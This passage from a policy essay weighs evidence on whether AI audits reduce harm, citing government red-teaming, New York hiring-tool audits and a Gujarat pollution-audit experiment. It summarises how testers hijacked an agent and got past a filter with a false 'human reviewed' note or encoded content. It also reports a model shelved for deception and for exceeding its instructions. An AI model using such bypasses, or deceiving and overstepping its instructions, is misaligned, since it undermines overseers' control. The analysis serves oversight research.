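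Larkfield needs the monitoring first, because an annual audit can't stop violations as they happen. It also needs the auditor, who can check whether the monitor covers every route to the model, whether anyone raised the alarm threshold to reduce the number of alarms, and how staff responded to the alarms they received. She could also stage 20 harmless violations during the year without warning the team, and report how many the monitor caught and how long staff took to respond.

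## What the evidence says about safety

An outside audit and the staff time to check alarms would cost Larkfield more than $1 million a year. Whether that money would prevent any harm is hard to establish, because researchers mostly measure earlier steps, such as whether a company published its audit. The evidence comes in four kinds:

| Kind of evidence | Example at Penhallow | What could still go wrong |
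|---|---|---|
| Organisations comply | Penhallow hires an auditor and publishes the result | The auditor misses the omitted foreign degrees |
| Checks find faults | The auditor discovers the omissions | Penhallow leaves the assistant as it is |
| Organisations fix the faults | Engineers change the assistant, and a new test finds fewer omissions | Recruiters reject the same applicants anyway |
| Harm falls | Penhallow turns away fewer qualified applicants than it would have without the audit | The improvement doesn't last |

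Suppose 100 employers use a faulty hiring tool. If 60 of them comply with an audit law, auditors find the fault at half of those, and 80 percent of the employers they warn fix it, then 24 employers fix their tools (60 × 0.5 × 0.8), while a compliance survey would show a rate of 60 percent. This calculation leaves out employers who fix their tools before the audit because they expect to be caught. This may be an audit law's largest effect, and researchers can detect it only by measuring harm.

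### Government testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented cases for generative AI come from two government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that these bodies had found and the companies had fixed.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the systems the agent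 could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Over the summer of 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement or the training of its classifiers, and AISI tried again. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak. They also set off many moderation flags while developing one, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

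Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers could get past an early filter by adding a note that falsely claimed a person had reviewed the material. The company fixed that flaw. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the filter didn't recognise them, and the company responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. The testers found some of the weaknesses only after release.

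These cases are good evidence that checks find faults and that companies fix them. The details come from the companies, but NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements, and the UK AI Security Institute endorsed the two accounts. The size of the improvement is less clear, because neither company reported how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, or measured whether fewer people misused its models.

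A better filter also doesn't protect anyone on a route where it isn't running, such as the one Anthropic's contractors used in 2025. Testing the filter more rigorously wouldn't have revealed that gap.

The results also transfer only partly to paid audits. CAISI and AISI did not work from a list of criteria or judge compliance. They had access that many auditors lack, including prototypes of the safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and the reasoning or scores of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries and that sustained work exposed more complex flaws than a single evaluation. The cases therefore support an AAL-2 audit with extensive red-teaming much more than they support a document review, although METR's document reviews led Anthropic to correct its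 risk reports.

### A cancelled release and a search through old logs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

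A pre-release check in September found a fault, and the company gave up a product launch because of it. That is stronger evidence than a patch, since patching takes little effort. Earlier the same month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. That finding led to stronger safeguards for release rather than a cancelled launch.

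Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model. The decision is also hard to credit to any law or audit, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another embarrassment would have hurt its business. Customers also don't want a coding agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A model that pleased its users but endangered other people would be a harder test of the same process.

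Logging mostly helps find faults. Anthropic could find the three cybersecurity test incidents it reported in July 2026, and later a fourth from January, because it had kept the transcripts. But nobody noticed the incidents until the company searched those transcripts, so the effect of logging is hard to separate from that of the monitoring or audit that uses the log.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

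If Penhallow hired people in New York City, it would face an audit requirement that it does not face in Europe. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 150 of 400 women, the ratio for women is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio, but it sets no minimum and does not require them to fix a tool with a low ratio.

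#### Who complied

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for posted audit reports and notices, searching as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other 95 percent weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or similar simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Because coverage depends on how the output is used, two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Penhallow could plausibly argue that a half-page summary isn't a simplified output and that its recruiters make the decisions. Wright and colleagues use the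 term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it.

An employer with a bad audit result may also be safer not publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also placed test calls about hiring tools to the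 city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the agency. Since the agency relied on complaints, most attempts to complain through 311 would have had no effect. The agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Agreeing to recommendations doesn't guarantee that they will be carried out. In 2023 the comptroller made recommendations about the city government's own use of AI, and by April 2026 the city had only partly followed them, according to City & State (2026). It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance and begun a process for assessing risks, but some of the assessments were voluntary and agencies reported their own tools.

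#### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

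The numbers in the reports look reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues note that in the smaller set of reports that Wright and colleagues studied, 96 percent of 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Employers with worse results may simply not have published them, and the ratios themselves are fragile. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 500 men and 255 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.85, but the audit leaves out 200 applicants of unknown sex, 60 of whom advanced. If all 200 were women, the true figures are:

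(255 + 60) / (500 + 200) = 0.45, and 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75

The tool would then fall below four-fifths. This is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change whether a tool met that threshold.

Merging data across jobs can hide bias even when the data is complete. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for a warehouse job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for an office job. The ratio between the lower and higher selection rates is 0.6 for each job, well below four-fifths. When the two jobs are merged, the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the official guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data this way across positions and even employers.

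Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and still produce a useless number.

#### Whether discrimination fell

Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. Researchers would need to know which employers use the tools and how applicants fared before the law, but the city collected data on neither. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could help, but measuring the tools' effects on people would not by itself show whether audits change those effects.

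The problem of scope applies less to Larkfield. Illinois defines a large frontier developer by computing power and revenue, so only a few companies qualify, and they are easy to guess. Weak criteria are a more serious concern for Larkfield because it also writes most of the rules that its auditor will apply. New York's experience applies most directly to Penhallow, which relies on its own judgment for its conformity assessment. Nobody outside the company may examine that assessment for years.

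### Audits that require a response

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform whose audit isn't fully positive has a month to report the measures it has taken or justify not following the auditor's recommendations.

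New York's law has no such step. A platform that ignores a finding must publicly explain why, and the next year's auditor can check whether it made the repairs it promised. The audits provide evidence about compliance and faults, and successive rounds can show whether platforms fix the faults, but they don't measure whether users are harmed less. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a count of negative opinions would be a poor measure of how dangerous the platforms are. Like the frontier AI laws, the Act requires companies to assess broad risks without a settled standard for a good assessment, and its auditors face the same difficulty that Larkfield's will.

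An older study of face-analysis software, from before the current generation of AI, shows more clearly what happens after an audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guessed the gender of people in photographs. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named:

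| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 1.5 percent |
| Megvii | Yes | 4.1 percent |
| IBM | Yes | 17.0 percent |
| Kairos | No | 22.5 percent |
| Amazon | No | 31.4 percent |

Error rates for this group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Such large improvements on the published fault suggest that the audit contributed to them. They don't prove it, because the researchers didn't choose the companies at random and had no earlier results for the other two companies. The retest also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to them.

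Some faults in generative AI, such as Penhallow's omitted degrees, are also easy to count before and after a repair. A developer is less likely to respond with such a clear repair to a finding that its model might deceive people in untested situations. A product that classifies everyone's face correctly can still do harm, for example by helping a government track its critics.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

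The strongest evidence that audit design can reduce harm comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Taking the required measurements properly cost up to about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing results.

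Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
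- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

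Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution when 59 percent actually did, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, explain the change.

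About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, a priority for the regulator, and air pollution barely changed. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

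This experiment provides the fourth kind of evidence, a measured fall in harm. But it tested all four changes as one package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. It also compared better audits with corrupted ones, so it doesn't show whether a corrupted audit is better than no audit.

#### How much of it applies to AI

| Condition in Gujarat | Larkfield | Penhallow |
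|---|---|---|
| A second team could repeat the measurement | Partly: it can rerun an evaluation, but nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly | Mostly: it can read the same applications and count the errors |
| Enough plants and auditors for random assignment | No: there are few frontier developers and few qualified auditors | Yes, if a regulator organised it, since many employers use such tools |
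| Someone other than the audited company paid | No | No |
| The regulator punished bad results | Partly: states can fine it, but mostly for breaking rules it wrote itself | Partly: the EU can fine it, but no mandatory audit would bring problems to light |

Penhallow's case is close enough that I expect a similar reform to work for hiring tools. For Larkfield, back-checks are the easiest part to copy. If a second firm repeats a random 20 percent of an auditor's tests, and the auditor has made up ten results, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. That would deter an auditor from inventing results, but not from choosing easy tests.

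Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity, and had done so at almost 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment. Without a credible penalty, a more truthful report on Larkfield might change very little.

### Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditing has had trained professionals, agreed criteria and legal duties for much longer than AI auditing, yet some financial audits still fail completely. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also sold it consulting services, had approved accounts that hid large debts.

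The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. A bank balance is among the easiest claims to check, because the auditor can ask the bank directly, but for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead. Another firm, KPMG, had carried out a special investigation and reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the company's business.

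People remember these cases because the audits failed, so they can't show how often audits fail or how many frauds they prevent. They do show that professional standards aren't enough when the auditor depends on the client for both money and evidence. An AI auditor at AAL-1 is in much the same position as EY was, since she accepts most of what the company tells her. Larkfield's auditor can avoid that mistake by getting evidence the company doesn't control wherever it exists, such as a cloud provider's record of how much computing Larkfield used. KPMG's work also supports letting a second firm examine the same evidence.

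### Could audits make things worse?

An accurate audit can do harm if people relax after reading it. Penhallow's auditor estimated that the company wrongly rejects at most 5.4 applicants a month, on the basis that recruiters fail to read no more than 5 percent of applications. Suppose the recruiters hear that the assistant passed its audit, and start skipping 30 percent:

40 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.09) ≈ 14.5 applicants a month

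That is above Penhallow's limit of 12, although the assistant hasn't changed and the auditor made no mistake.

A weak audit can also give the public false reassurance. Local Law 144 did not make companies prove that their hiring software wasn't racist or sexist, but Gerchick and colleagues recount that some news outlets described it that way in 2023. A politician who believed the coverage would see no need for a better law, and an applicant might trust a tool because someone had audited it. The company chooses the auditor and often the scope, and staff who might have looked for unfamiliar dangers spend their time filing evidence about familiar ones. On this view, a weak audit is worse than none, because without an audit people would know that nobody had checked.

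Defenders of audits can point out that the outcome depends on the rules. In Gujarat, audit firms that had been filing false reports began to file ones that were close to accurate once their pay stopped depending on the plants they audited. The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses that the companies had missed, and these would have remained if everyone had waited for a perfect auditing system. New York's law was useful too, because even a bad public audit gives critics something to examine, unlike a company's private assurances. The comptroller could find 17 potential problems, and Gerchick and colleagues could expose the missing data, only because employers had published their audits.

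I find this reply convincing for audits in which someone tests the system and someone else can check the tester's work. It is much weaker for the audits most companies can buy today, because the client selects and pays the auditor and may decide what the public reads. Gujarat ran its old audit system for more than a decade before the experiment, even though the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that it produced unreliable information. People who defend a weak audit as a first step should therefore say what comes next and when.

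### A trial that could measure the effect

Illinois's audit requirement won't provide a good natural experiment. All large developers have to start audits in 2028, and a developer that improves its model for Illinois will sell the same model everywhere, so there will be no similar unaudited group to compare them with.

Companies like Penhallow are much easier to study. Researchers could recruit several hundred employers that use AI to screen applicants, and randomly choose half to be audited this year and the rest a year later. As in Gujarat, auditors would be assigned at random and paid centrally, and their work would be back-checked. Before the second group's audits began, the researchers would send every employer realistic applications from fictional people who clearly met the requirements, some with foreign degrees, and count how many it rejected. They would need to use the same measure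 for both groups, because if they relied on faults that companies reported, the audited group would look worse just from having had more of its faults found.

Suppose employers without an audit wrongly reject 10 percent of these applicants, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 7 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about:

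7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350 applications

That assumes each application is independent, but an employer tends to treat its applicants alike. With ten applications per employer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 2,600 applications, or 260 employers, for each group.

A trial with the same 520 employers could also separate the effect of logging. The researchers would divide them into four groups of 130. One group would get detailed logs and a weekly review, one would get an audit, one would get both, and one would get neither. Comparing the 260 employers that got the logging package with the 260 that didn't would give its average effect. Audits probably work better with good logs, but measuring that extra benefit precisely would take a larger trial.

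This design won't work for Larkfield's worst risks. Suppose each of ten frontier developers had a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in any year, and audits halved that chance for five of them. Over five years, the five developers without audits would have 2.5 incidents on average and the five with audits 1.25. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and it would be wrong to wait for catastrophes to find out whether audits work.

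Researchers could randomise within a developer instead. If Larkfield had 40 internal systems that used its model, an auditor could examine a random 20 in spring and the rest in autumn. In summer, a separate team that didn't know which systems had been audited would attack all 40 and record how many attacks succeeded and how quickly staff noticed. Larkfield's engineers would probably apply some of the auditor's lessons to the other 20 systems, which would make the audit look less effective than it was. The trial would still show whether an audit makes systems harder to break into, but concluding that audits reduce catastrophes would also require an argument about how catastrophes happen.
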